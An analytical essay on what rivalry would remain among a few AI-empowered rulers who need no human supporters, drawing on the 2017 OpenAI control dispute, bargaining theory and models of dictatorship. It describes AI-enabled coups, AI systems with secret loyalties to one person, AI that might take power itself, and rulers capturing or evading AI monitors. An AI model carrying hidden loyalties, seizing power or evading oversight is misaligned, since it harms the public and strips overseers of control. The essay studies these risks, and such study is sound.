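# Sources of rivalry among rulers who no longer represent any constituency

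## A handful of rulers with no followers to answer to

Juntas, politburos and triumvirates all put power in a few hands, but their members have rarely quarrelled only on their own behalf. An admiral wants ships because he relies on the navy's support, and a party boss from the south wants roads built there. Each has a constituency, meaning people or organisations he must serve because he needs their support. Several researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that machines could one day do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so that a few people could hold decisive force without needing anyone outside the group to keep it. It is an open question what would still divide such rulers and whether they could bargain their differences away. No such group has ever existed, so any answer has to rely on models, the history of rulers who did have followers, and conjecture.

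One recent quarrel gives some idea of what rulers without followers might still fight over. In 2017 four founders of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, argued over who would control it. They were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the scientist Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, the laboratory's biggest financial backer. All four hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any task a person can, and by that summer they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars, and a for-profit company to raise the money. The talks failed and Musk left in 2018. He later sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, accusing them of betraying the charity's mission. The trial, in Oakland in April and May 2026, put the negotiations on the public record.

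Witnesses disagree about how much Musk asked for. Altman told the jury that Musk first suggested 90% of the equity and later lowered the figure, though never below a majority, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Brockman testified that Musk "needed full control" and that Musk said he would decide when to give it up, as Seetharaman and Stempel reported for Reuters. Musk said he intended his majority to dilute quickly as investors joined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). A September 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) published while it was a party to the case, partly supports both sides' accounts. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and he sketched a board of sixteen on which he would end up with a quarter of the influence.

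Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control of OpenAI to the early days, and that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) quotes Altman's recollection that Musk had not thought about it much but supposed he might pass it to his children. Altman was recalling a remark that his opponent in the lawsuit had made nearly nine years earlier, and Musk's lawyer spent much of the cross-examination questioning Altman's honesty.

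A letter that Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017 is better evidence, because they wrote it at the time and risked losing Musk's funding. They feared that he would keep absolute control as the company neared AGI, whatever his intentions at the time. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought a company on its way to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. Scholars of bargaining call this a commitment problem. A deal that everyone might accept fails because one party will later gain by breaking it and cannot prove in advance that he won't. Musk replied the same afternoon that he had had enough and would stop funding them. At the trial he said that the others had gone back on what they had agreed.

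No court has decided which account of what happened in 2017 is true. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

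These founders were far from being rulers, and each of them depended on outsiders. Musk had leverage through his donations, and the scientists had it because they could leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned five days later after employees protested. OpenAI's lawyer reminded the jury that two state attorneys general oversee its foundation, and the dispute ended before a judge whom neither side could overrule. Without the donors, the staff and the court, the dispute over control would remain, and only a bargain or force could end it.

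### Why rulers have needed supporters

Selectorate theory explains how rulers depend on other people. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, 2003) distinguishes the selectorate, everyone with some formal say in choosing the ruler, from the winning coalition, the members whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. The coalition may be tens of millions of voters or a few hundred officers. The ruler has to reward it with private benefits such as money and posts or with public goods such as roads and courts, and its size determines which is cheaper. If a ruler has $1 billion to spend, 500 officers could get $2 million each, more than any road is worth to an officer. Among 20 million voters the same sum is $50 each, so a road is the better way to keep their support. If a challenger needs *W* supporters out of a selectorate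 of *S*, someone who deserts to him has only about a *W*/*S* chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. The smaller that fraction, the less the incumbent has to pay to keep his supporters.

In every regime the four examined, *W* was at least a handful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could bring it close to zero. They too start from the point that even dictators rely on others, which spreads power through society because armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. But an AI workforce could be loyal to one person or a few. They imagine a government that hastily buys robot soldiers and has them trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. Strikes lose their force once machines can replace the strikers. Eventually a ruler could do without even the allies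 who helped him to power, going further than any earlier tyrant could.

*AI-Enabled Coups* names three risk factors. The first is loyal machines. The second is secret loyalties, hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve one person while it appears to serve others. The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep for themselves the systems that are best at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyber attack. The paper estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as good as a human expert, if each copy were as efficient as a brain. Plotters would not need to command the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out. Exclusive access would help a small group win power, and loyal machines would let it rule without owing anyone anything.

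All of this assumes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and robots good enough to replace soldiers and labourers. It also assumes that the replacement is nearly complete. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect full automation to come suddenly. As long as a ruling group depends on a few hundred engineers to keep the machines running, those engineers are a winning coalition and can demand concessions.

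### What there would be left to quarrel about

Some familiar disputes should disappear when rulers no longer need followers. A co-ruler, meaning a member of the ruling group, would have no reason to demand grain or offices for a province whose support he did not need, or to fight for the budget of a ministry whose staff could neither help nor hurt him. He could also compromise without fearing that his own side would replace him with a hardliner, a fear that has wrecked many settlements. But followers also restrain rulers, because officers can refuse to attack a rival general's troops and an army of obedient machines would not.

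At least five sources of rivalry do not depend on having followers, and all of them turn up in the OpenAI dispute:

1. Succession. Someone has to inherit a ruler's share of power, or the rulers have to agree that nobody will. The founders' question to Musk about his death was a question about this.
2. Ambition, the wish to stand first for its own sake. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that Musk insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he also said that he hated the job. They asked Altman, too, why the title mattered so much to him.
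3. Opposed plans for the future. Brockman testified that Musk, on leaving, told the staff that he would not work on safety because catching up with competitors came first, KTVU reported. That is Brockman's version of the speech.
4. Shares of resources. Musk's liaison with the founders reported in September 2017 that he would hardly move from a stake of 50 to 60%, and by OpenAI's account he said that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.
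5. Unequal control of AI. Sutskever and Brockman's central complaint was that the proposed structure gave one of them a path to sole control over the AGI itself.

The founders had employees and donors to consider, but none of these disagreements was on behalf of those people. This is some reason to think that the five sources of rivalry would persist without constituencies. The evidence is weak because it comes from one case, and equity in a start-up is very different from a share in governing the world.

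### How long such a regime could last

Supporters are also one of the main causes of regime collapse, so a regime that needed none might last much longer than any in history. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) counts a feature of the future as locked in from a certain moment if its long-run course was notably uncertain before then and much less so afterwards. More loosely, an outcome is locked in if it is very unlikely to change for a very long time, as human extinction would be. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) described key aspects of civilisation becoming "almost impossible to change", but *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this wording because it requires saying for whom change is almost impossible.

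"AGI and Lock-in" argues that people with AGI could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years. A written constitution doesn't show what its framers would have thought of a case they never imagined, but the institution could store a mind able to answer such questions and start a fresh copy whenever it needed a ruling. If it kept many copies of every file and trusted the majority, the chance of random damage corrupting the record would fall exponentially with the number of copies. If it scattered the copies across the planet, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

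Preserving a set of values does not ensure that anyone will act on them, and AI systems that keep learning may drift away from them. So the institution would regularly return its systems to an earlier, tested state, ask many copies with different histories about important questions, and have less experienced copies check the work of more experienced ones. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy. Human-level AI would be enough for this, and an institution that could ban its competitors could use slow and expensive methods to keep its systems acting on those values.

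The institution would also face enemies and accidents. Loyal AI systems would greatly outnumber people, and the institution could assign one to watch each person. In 2022, computing power on the scale of a human brain already rented for about $10 an hour. The paper cites an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the risk of a natural existential catastrophe this century. At a constant rate, this would mean an average wait of about a million years, and machines that need neither crops nor sunlight should survive better than humans. The main exception the paper allows is meeting an alien civilisation.

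They consider the steps about memory and defence solid and the one about motivation less certain. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it.

To show that past instability is a poor guide to the future, the three authors review why states have failed before: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change that favours new values, and internal rebellion. They don't present the list as exhaustive, and it leaves out quarrels among people who hold power together. Two entries come close, struggles over succession and coups by a regime's essential supporters. But their solution to such coups is to automate the supporters, which would work against a colonel, whom the regime can replace with a machine, but not against a co-ruler who has machines of his own.

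Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have already agreed to found the institution, and that nobody contests its dominance. They say that reaching agreement looks like a much larger obstacle than cost, and suggest that AI systems built jointly by the parties might overcome it. They also briefly note that parts of an institution with slightly different values could come into conflict. They argue that an institution with one settled purpose could outlast every state there has been, but this leaves open whether five people with different purposes could agree on one.

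### Limits of the evidence, and four views

Every ruler on record had followers. When two oligarchs kept the peace, historians can seldom tell how much each feared the other and how much he feared that his own men would desert. All historical evidence about rulers without followers is therefore by analogy, and it could overstate or understate the rivalry among them.

The question also depends on AI systems obeying the rulers. Davidson and colleagues observe that if the systems secretly have other goals, a coup might succeed for a time and the systems might then take power themselves. The rulers' disagreements would then hardly matter. Even if the systems obey reliably, somebody has to decide whose order prevails when the rulers disagree.

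There are four main views of what would happen if the machines obeyed their rulers. The rulers might settle, since almost any division of a very rich world would suit each of them better than a war. The group might shrink to a single ruler, as the stronger members at each stage expel the rest and take their shares. Several rulers might stay in place, each protecting the others for fear of being expelled next. Or the rivals might seek allies outside the group, bringing back into politics the people whom the machines had made unnecessary.

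## The view that rulers could settle every dispute by bargaining

The most hopeful of the four views is that rulers without followers would have no good reason to fight one another. Fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over, so there should be a way to share it that leaves each of them better off than fighting would. The argument comes from the study of war between states, and most scholars now start from the version in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

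Fearon argued that a country that wins a province by war would have done better still to get it by treaty. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will take lives and money, so they have a reason to look for terms close to what a war would probably bring. Explaining a war therefore means explaining what stopped them from finding such terms or keeping to them. Many historians and political scientists had treated war as a gamble that leaders sometimes found worth taking, which Fearon thought missed this puzzle. An essay published by IGCC (2025), the University of California's institute on global conflict, describes his change of perspective as a paradigm shift, similar in form to the one Copernicus began, though much less important.

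### The bargaining range

Two co-rulers, A and B, might disagree about how to divide something, such as the output of the world's factories. The whole of it counts as 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Either way, A loses *a* and B loses *b* from the fighting, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, a fight is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B.

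A should prefer any share *x* above *p* − *a* to fighting. B keeps the remainder, 1 − *x*, and should prefer that to fighting as long as it exceeds 1 − *p* − *b*, or equivalently, as long as *x* is below *p* + *b*. So both should prefer any share for A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* to fighting. These shares form the bargaining range.

Suppose rulers A and B dispute a prize, A would win a fight six times in ten, and each would lose a tenth of the prize's value by fighting. A can then expect 0.5 of the prize from a fight and B 0.3. Both would do better with a peaceful settlement that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of that range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so the range exists whenever fighting would cause either side a loss.

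However, a peaceful settlement need not be generous. If A would win a fight 95 times in 100, B's expected gain from fighting is negative (0.05 − 0.1), so A could demand the whole prize and get it without fighting. The argument implies that rulers will avoid fighting, but some may lose power in the settlement.

So far A and B have cared only about the average outcome. Most people would rather have half a fortune than toss a coin for all of it, and rulers who are similarly cautious would prefer a wider range of deals to fighting. If each ruler values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the world is worth half as much to him as the whole, the range at the same odds would run from 0.36 to 0.84 even if fighting caused no losses. Fearon assumes that leaders are either cautious or indifferent to risk, and he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

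How much a war's damage matters also depends on what the winner gets. Wrecking a tenth of the world's factories is a serious loss if only the factories are at stake, but a small one if the winner gets everything that humanity might ever build. The bargaining range would therefore be narrower for a ruler who cared about all of that.

### How a deal can fail

Fearon found three at least logically possible reasons why two rational sides might fight even when a range of good deals exists: private information they have reason to lie about, promises they cannot trust, and prizes they cannot divide.

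Private information can lead to war even when two rulers agree entirely about who is stronger. Suppose the odds are still 0.6 and both rulers know them, but A doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would be 0.05 or 0.3, and thinks the two equally likely. If A demands 0.65, B will give way in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will give way if his losses would be high and fight if they would be low. A then has an even chance of getting 0.9 or a fight worth 0.5 to him, which averages 0.7. So A demands 0.9 and accepts an even chance of war.

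B can't prevent this by saying that his costs of fighting are low, because he would say so whether or not it was true. Fearon proved that in a game of this kind, announcements that carry no risk or expense don't change the risk of war. The messages that do convey information tend to be dangerous ones, such as mobilising an army, which a side unwilling to fight would be afraid to send.

The same difficulty affects judgements of strength. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even, provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew how much its army had improved. Its leaders could not persuade the Russians by telling them so, and explaining how they meant to win would have made winning harder. A co-ruler whose strength lay in a secret way into his rivals' computers would be in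 a similar position, because they would block it as soon as he revealed it.

Uncertainty about a ruler's strength is less of an obstacle to bargaining when the ruler can safely display it. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, imagine a country that would win a war with probability 3/4 if strong and 1/4 if weak. If it can prove its strength, it receives about three quarters of the prize, but if it offers no proof, the other side assumes it is weak and gives it a quarter. They think this helps explain military parades and public nuclear tests.

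Commitment problems, like the one that worried OpenAI's founders in 2017, can arise even when no one is hiding information. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

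Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if he strikes first and 0.45 if B does. If war costs each of them 0.1, A will keep the peace only if his share is above 0.65, and B only if A's share is below 0.55, so no share satisfies both. Both would prefer any division between 0.5 and 0.7 to a war without surprise, but none would hold. This happens whenever the advantage of surprise, here 0.3, is larger than the combined costs of fighting, here 0.2. Fearon doubted that many wars were as stark as this. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of peaceful divisions, so that other troubles are more likely to end in war.

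Promises also fail when one side expects to grow stronger. The declining side may attack early, less because it fears a later attack than because it fears the terms it would then have to accept. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces all of these failures to large, rapid shifts in power. A concession can itself cause such a shift. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny Finnish islands for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

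Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to share. The quarrel that set off the Franco-Prussian War was about which prince should be king of Spain. Fearon gave little weight to this explanation for war. The claimants could in principle have taken turns, or one could have paid the other, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate building contracts without a war. Powell generalized this reply by treating war as a destructive lottery, which the two sides could replace with a harmless one at the same odds. If A would get the throne with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the harmless lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while fighting is worth only 0.5 and 0.3 because of the damage it does. The argument holds even for people who like to gamble.

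But suppose A wins the draw. B now has nothing and could still expect 0.3 from a fight, so he has good reason to break the agreement. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. Bargaining over an indivisible prize is therefore a commitment problem too, and Powell's revision leaves two reasons for war instead of three. For a ruling group, this means that a bargain over succession or the top title need not fail just because the prize cannot be divided. It is harder to say what would make the loser accept the result.

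### A laboratory test

Researchers can seldom use historical records to separate the effect of secrets from that of untrustworthy promises. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tried to do so by having people play a bargaining game under different rules.

Under the instructions reproduced with *Rationalist Experiments on War*, each player acted as a national leader bargaining over 10 points worth 50 cents each. The computer randomly assigned the roles of Country A and Country B and changed the pairings after every round. In the first stage the countries were equally strong, and a war gave each of them 5 points minus its own costs. In the second stage A was stronger, and a war gave A 7 points and B 3, again minus costs. A first proposed a division, and B could accept it or fight at once. If B accepted, A confirmed the demand in the second stage and B chose again.

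In the enforcement condition, the computer held A to the original demand, while in the other condition A could raise the demand after becoming stronger. Some players knew both sides' costs of war, and others knew only their own.

When a war costs each side 2 points and both know it, the theory predicts that the outcome depends on whether A can change its demand. If the computer binds A to its demand, A should ask for 7 and B should take the remaining 3, which is as much as B could get from an early war. If A is free to change the demand, B can foresee that A will demand 9 in the second stage, because a war would by then be worth only 1 point to B. B should therefore fight at the start, which leaves each country with 3 of the 10 points they had to share.

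Quek found that people fought far more often when one side could go back on the first demand. Hiding the costs of war made no significant difference while power was shifting. A case study of Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War was consistent with these results.

The players stood to win a few dollars, and nobody could get hurt. Quek argues that real leaders would be less trusting with lives at stake, in which case the experiment understates the effect of weak promises. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show it. The result on secrecy applies more narrowly, because it comes from games in which one side was about to become stronger, and secrets might matter more between rulers whose strength was steady. Still, the experiment isolates the main requirement for the hopeful view to hold, which is some way to keep rulers to their promises, as the computer kept A to his. One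 candidate is an enforcer AI, meaning an AI system given force and fixed rules so that it can punish whoever breaks an agreement.

### Why a few rulers might bargain better than states

Fearon deliberately left domestic politics out of his model, although he thought quarrels inside states were a very important cause of war in practice. Each state in the model behaves like a single person with settled preferences, which no real state does. Co-rulers without constituencies would fit the model better than states do.

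Three or four rulers can meet in one room, and none of them needs a parliament to approve what they agree. Jackson and Morelli add two causes of war to Fearon's list, one of which is that leaders may gain from a war that harms their people. A ruler who acts only for himself can't have that conflict of interest. Jackson and Morelli also observe that a country with many factions may not have consistent preferences, since each option can lose a majority vote to another, and that this makes the country hard to bargain with. They describe the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians as one that appears to have two sides but involves many more.

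Followers also make disputed things harder to divide. Before the age of nationalism, princes bought, sold and partitioned land. Their successors in the twentieth century found this much harder, partly because of how voters would react. People in Spain would not have accepted two claimants taking turns as king, whatever the claimants themselves thought. Co-rulers whose subjects had no power over them could trade provinces as freely as eighteenth-century princes did, and in a world made rich by AI they would have plenty to offer each other in return.

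They might also have better advice. Fearon remarked that he knew of no clear case in which a government in a crisis had taken the enemy's refusal to back down as evidence that its own chances of winning were worse than it had thought. Rational leaders ought to make this inference all the time, and an AI adviser could be built to make it. This is conjecture. Such advice would help only with errors of judgement, and good advisers would also tell each ruler which facts to hide.

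Rulers without followers would find it easier to accept a deal, but they would also have more trouble showing which deals they would fight to avoid. A prime minister who promises in public to defend an island will lose support at home if he backs down, so his enemies have some reason to believe him. Fearon notes that a perfectly secure leadership cannot make its threats credible this way and has to rely on its reputation abroad, expensive mobilisation or limited fighting. Gallop (2016), reviewing earlier models of bargaining among more than two actors, reports that adding a domestic actor has generally helped a state to show its resolve and avoid war.

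Rulers who no longer need soldiers and taxpayers could also lose less by going to war. A leader who loses a war usually loses support, and the more supporters he needs, the more this deters him. A ruler with no supporters would lose machines, which he could replace, though he might also lose his life. The bargaining range is only as wide as the losses from fighting, so when those losses are small, there is little room for mistakes. The model also rests on the assumption that nobody wants to fight for its own sake. Spite, or a wish to see a rival humiliated, could eliminate the range.

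### Shares in proportion to strength

Even if the rulers would accept a range of deals, they still have to pick one. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) proposes that each side get roughly what its chance of winning is worth, and he applies this to people with different values competing to control the first AGI.

He imagines deep ecologists, who want to keep nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals. Both sides value total control at 100 and have an even chance of winning it, so fighting on is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care most about large animals and the variety of species. The welfarists could therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, mainly insects that the ecologists would hardly miss, and replace some others with robots. Each side might then value the outcome at about 60. If the odds are 80 to 20, the outcome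 in one illustrative version of his model is worth about 88 to the stronger side and about 34 to the weaker side.

Fighting wastes nothing in this example. The two sides gain from a deal because they want somewhat different things, which gives rulers a second reason to settle, besides avoiding the waste that Fearon starts from. Tomasik adds a third reason, which works like insurance. Someone who mainly wants one immortal copy of himself would do much better with a guaranteed small share of the universe than with a small chance of owning it all.

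He is frank about where this stops working:

- Some people may value resources more than proportionally. If a mind twice as large is worth four times as much, half of all matter gives only a quarter of the possible value, and a coin toss for everything is the better bet.
- People with sacred values may become less willing to compromise when someone offers them money.
- Two sides that are indifferent to risk and want completely incompatible things, such as a universe of paperclips and a universe of staples, gain nothing from a sure split over a free lottery. Only the cost of the fight would give them a reason to settle.
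- Contracts and courts hold compromises together in peaceful societies, and a faction that already controlled everything would have no opponent to hold it to its word.

Under this rule, a person with no chance of winning has no claim to a share, so the people whom the machines had replaced would receive only what some ruler wanted them to have. Tomasik regrets that power decides the shares but sees no alternative.

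### From two rulers to three

All of these arguments either concern two sides or assume that each of several sides only compares a deal with fighting alone. But when there are three rulers, two can join forces against the third. Jackson and Morelli describe three equally strong countries, any two of which could easily defeat the third, and conclude that no bargain among them is stable. A short calculation shows how much a war would have to destroy for a bargain to be stable.

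Suppose any pair can seize everything, at the cost of a fraction *k* of the whole. The pair then has 1 − *k* to share, so its members will leave an existing division alone only if they already hold at least that much between them. Call the three shares *x*, *y* and *z*. A division is safe from every pair only if all three of these conditions hold:

- *x* + *y* ≥ 1 − *k*
- *y* + *z* ≥ 1 − *k*
- *x* + *z* ≥ 1 − *k*

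Adding the three inequalities counts each share twice, which gives 2(*x* + *y* + *z*) ≥ 3(1 − *k*). The shares add up to 1, so 2 ≥ 3(1 − *k*), and *k* must be at least one third.

If a seizure would destroy only a tenth of the whole, equal thirds are not safe. Two rulers who hold 0.67 between them could seize everything and end up with 0.9, or 0.45 each. The third ruler could then offer one of them 0.5 to change sides and still keep 0.4 for himself, and the ruler left out would have reason to make a better offer. Between two rulers, any loss from fighting, however small, leaves room for a deal that both prefer. Among three, no division is safe unless fighting would destroy at least a third of the whole. If there are five rulers and any three could seize the whole, that threshold rises to two fifths.

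This refutes one inference in the hopeful view: that because war is wasteful, there is a settlement nobody could gain by overturning. It does not affect Fearon's result for two sides, and all three rulers would still prefer equal thirds to a war of each against the others.

The sum also does not show that the rulers would fight. It assumes that a pair is certain to win and that its members can trust each other to share the proceeds. Once the third ruler is gone, the other two face each other alone, and one who expected to lose that contest might prefer to leave things as they were. The third ruler might also surrender to the threat without a battle. *Multilateral War Bargaining*, by Krainin, analyses a model with three players, full information and a single round of bargaining. War never happens in the model and a stable outcome always exists, although the threat of war determines who allies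 with whom. Krainin's definition of stability differs from the pairwise test used here, so the two results are compatible.

Enforcement would not fully supply the missing step either. Jackson and Morelli stress that the problem they identify remains even when everyone is fully informed, the prize is divisible and agreements are binding. An enforcer could protect an equal split once all three rulers had agreed to it, but any two of them could refuse it and make a binding agreement with each other to take the whole prize.

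## The view that a small group shrinks to a single ruler

If two of three rulers expelled the third and divided his share, they would then become each other's rivals. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that collective rule tends to end through such conflicts. Sooner or later, one member of a junta begins to gather more power than his colleagues. He becomes dictator if he succeeds. Otherwise the others remove him, since they have every reason to expect another attempt, which leaves a smaller group in the same position as before.

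The argument doesn't require plots to be frequent. In a group of five, four failed attempts would leave one ruler if each plotter were removed. With one attempt every fifty years on average, the group would shrink to one in about two centuries, or sooner if any attempt succeeded. Juntas have rarely had to plan that far ahead, but a regime of the kind that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, built to last for millions of years, would have to.

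Tullock's argument that a small group shrinks to a single ruler works only if nobody replaces the members who fall. Juntas and politburos usually do replace them, because when an admiral falls, the other naval officers still want a representative. Rulers without constituencies would feel no such pressure, and each newcomer would reduce their shares. So the argument may fit them better than it fits past juntas, although a weaker ruler might still promote somebody as an ally against a stronger one.

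The prediction of a single ruler also assumes that the survivors keep joining in expulsions. Later theorists have argued formally that a member who expects to be expelled next will refuse to join, and this argument is the basis of the view that fear keeps several rulers in place.

### How a leader outgrows his allies

Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, offers an explanation of how one member could get ahead while all the others were watching him. He models a dictator and a ruling coalition, the allies who share power with him and could still remove him. No court stands above them, so each side's share of power is only as secure as the violence that backs it. The dictator can use his position to take more than his share. The allies can try to deter him by threatening a coup, but a coup is dangerous and may fail, and they have only uncertain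 signs of what he is doing.

Suppose, for example, that the allies hold 50 of the 100 units there are to share. A coup would have a 0.8 chance of restoring that share under a new leader and would otherwise leave them with nothing, so its expected value to them is 40. If the dictator takes 8 of their units, they still have 42 and would rather accept the loss than fight. But he spends the 8 on loyal officers, which lowers a coup's chance of success to 0.6 and its expected value to 30. He can then take another 10 units and leave the allies with 32, still more than they could expect from a coup.

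Allies who foresaw the whole sequence would rebel at the dictator's first step, while a coup was still worth 40, but they may hold back because they can't tell whether he has taken it. A new commander of the palace guard could be the start of a seizure of power or an ordinary appointment. Suppose the allies think there is a 20% chance that the dictator is cheating, and that such an appointment occurs 80% of the time if he is and 20% of the time if he isn't. After seeing one, they should put the chance that he is cheating at 50%. Half of the coups they launched on such evidence would be against a leader who had kept his word, but if they ignored it, he could take as much power as he liked.

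Svolik calls an autocrat contested as long as his allies can credibly threaten to remove him, and established once he has taken so much power that they no longer can. From then on he shares only as much power as he chooses, and his former partners work for him. Many leaders never get that far, because each grab for power carries some risk of provoking a coup before they are strong enough to survive it.

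Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, explain how a small group shrinks to a single ruler by combining commitment problems with imperfect information about the dictator's actions. The dictator in Svolik's model causes the power shift himself, in steps small enough to deny, unlike a country that simply grows stronger than its neighbour.

Stalin's rise is the best-known example. *And Then There Was One!* (2012), a chapter by Svolik, describes how he gradually defeated his actual and potential rivals in the Soviet leadership and then brought the main institutions under his personal authority. He sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and had defeated Bukharin too by the end of 1929. At each stage, the remaining leaders helped him remove someone who might later have helped them.

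The same chapter quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who sees only two kinds of supreme authority in Soviet history, oligarchy and dictatorship, and finds dictatorship only under Stalin. This is a problem for Tullock's argument, because a group ruled again after Stalin died in 1953, and on Khlevniuk's account none of its later leaders restored the dictatorship in the remaining 38 years of Soviet rule. The group also continued to admit new members.

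### What the records of dictators show

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite Svolik's estimate that coups deposed 205, or more than two-thirds, of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by irregular means between 1945 and 2002. Irregular means also include uprisings, assassinations and foreign invasions, but not natural death in office or a handover of power under the regime's own rules. Svolik uses "coup" for any removal by insiders, whether ministers or soldiers.

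Insiders' share of all departures must therefore be smaller than two-thirds. Gehlbach and colleagues report that Svolik also found that about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Multiplying the two shares puts insiders' share of all departures at about 44%. This is only a rough guess, because the two counts may not cover the same departures, but it is close to the share of changes that Gehlbach and colleagues say involved the military, which is almost half.

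Even at 44%, colleagues and subordinates would be a bigger danger to dictators than crowds. But this isn't evidence that ruling groups shrink. A leader removed by insiders still faced challengers, and someone else usually takes his place, leading a group that may be as large as before.

Svolik's model predicts that if some leaders become established, a leader's risk of losing power to insiders should fall the longer he stays in office, and in Svolik's data it does. But the risk would also fall if leaders simply differed in strength from the start. Suppose half of them face a 30% risk of a coup every year and the other half 5%, and none of them gains power over time. The average risk starts at 17.5% and falls to about 9.5% after five years, because most of the vulnerable leaders have gone. So the falling risk is consistent with leaders gaining power over their allies, but it doesn't prove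 that they did.

Other political scientists have tried to measure the concentration of power directly. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), scored dictatorships year by year on matters such as whether the leader personally controlled appointments and the security services. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the separate components of these data, for 1946 to 2010, to trace how dictators take over decisions from their top allies. These scores measure personal rule as a matter of degree, so they don't directly show the proportion of juntas that became one-man regimes, which would best test Tullock's argument.

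This research deals more with when power becomes concentrated. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude from their review of earlier work that personal rule emerges when a dictator has some advantage that lets him escape his allies' control and the threat of a coup. Geddes, Wright and Frantz emphasise divisions among the allies. A leader has to satisfy all of a united group, but can bargain with several factions separately and play them off against each other. They cite Islam Karimov, the last Communist leader of Soviet Uzbekistan, who made himself independent of the party in which he and the rest of the country's elite had spent their careers. A 2021 conference paper, *When Do Dictators Go It Alone?*, proposes that autocrats concentrate power when the elites left over from the previous leadership fail to keep watch on them. It tests this on 60 transitions between authoritarian leaders and on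 case studies of China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Vietnam.

Many ruling groups never shrink to a single ruler, and the evidence does not show that this familiar outcome is the normal one. Egorov and Sonin cite researchers who argue that "winner-take-all" is a misleading description of authoritarian politics, because in many regimes several factions coexist and none can defeat the others.

### What AI would change

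A dictator who appoints his friends or moves troops towards the capital can't entirely hide it, and the people who carry out his orders may talk. A co-ruler might instead make the AI systems that the whole group used secretly loyal to him, or divert computing power to a private model, and leave very little for anyone to notice. Suppose that in the earlier example a cheating ruler showed suspicious signs only 40% of the time, and that false alarms stayed at 20%. The chance that a suspected ruler was guilty would fall from one half to one third. The other rulers would then have less reason to act on their suspicions, so a cheater would have less to fear from them.

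Better surveillance could protect a small group of rulers or help one of them take over, depending on who controls the monitors and whether the others can check them. If AI monitors reported to all the rulers alike, the group could punish a power grab at the first step, while the others were still strong enough to do so. If the monitors flagged 95% of real grabs and only 5% of innocent acts, and one in five acts was a real grab, a flagged ruler would be guilty about 83% of the time. But if one ruler managed the monitors, he could read his rivals' plans while hiding his own, which would put him in a better position than Stalin ever was.

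A ruler who can use force without accomplices can more easily keep a plot secret. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of giving it away, it has about a 36% chance of staying secret. If the plotter uses obedient machines instead, there is nobody to betray him. A ruler planning to stop him has the same advantage, because he no longer has to persuade nervous colonels to join him. He may still want his fellow rulers to share the risk, though, and each of them may prefer to wait for someone else to act. Much depends on how quickly AI could widen one ruler's lead, and historical coups offer little guidance on that.

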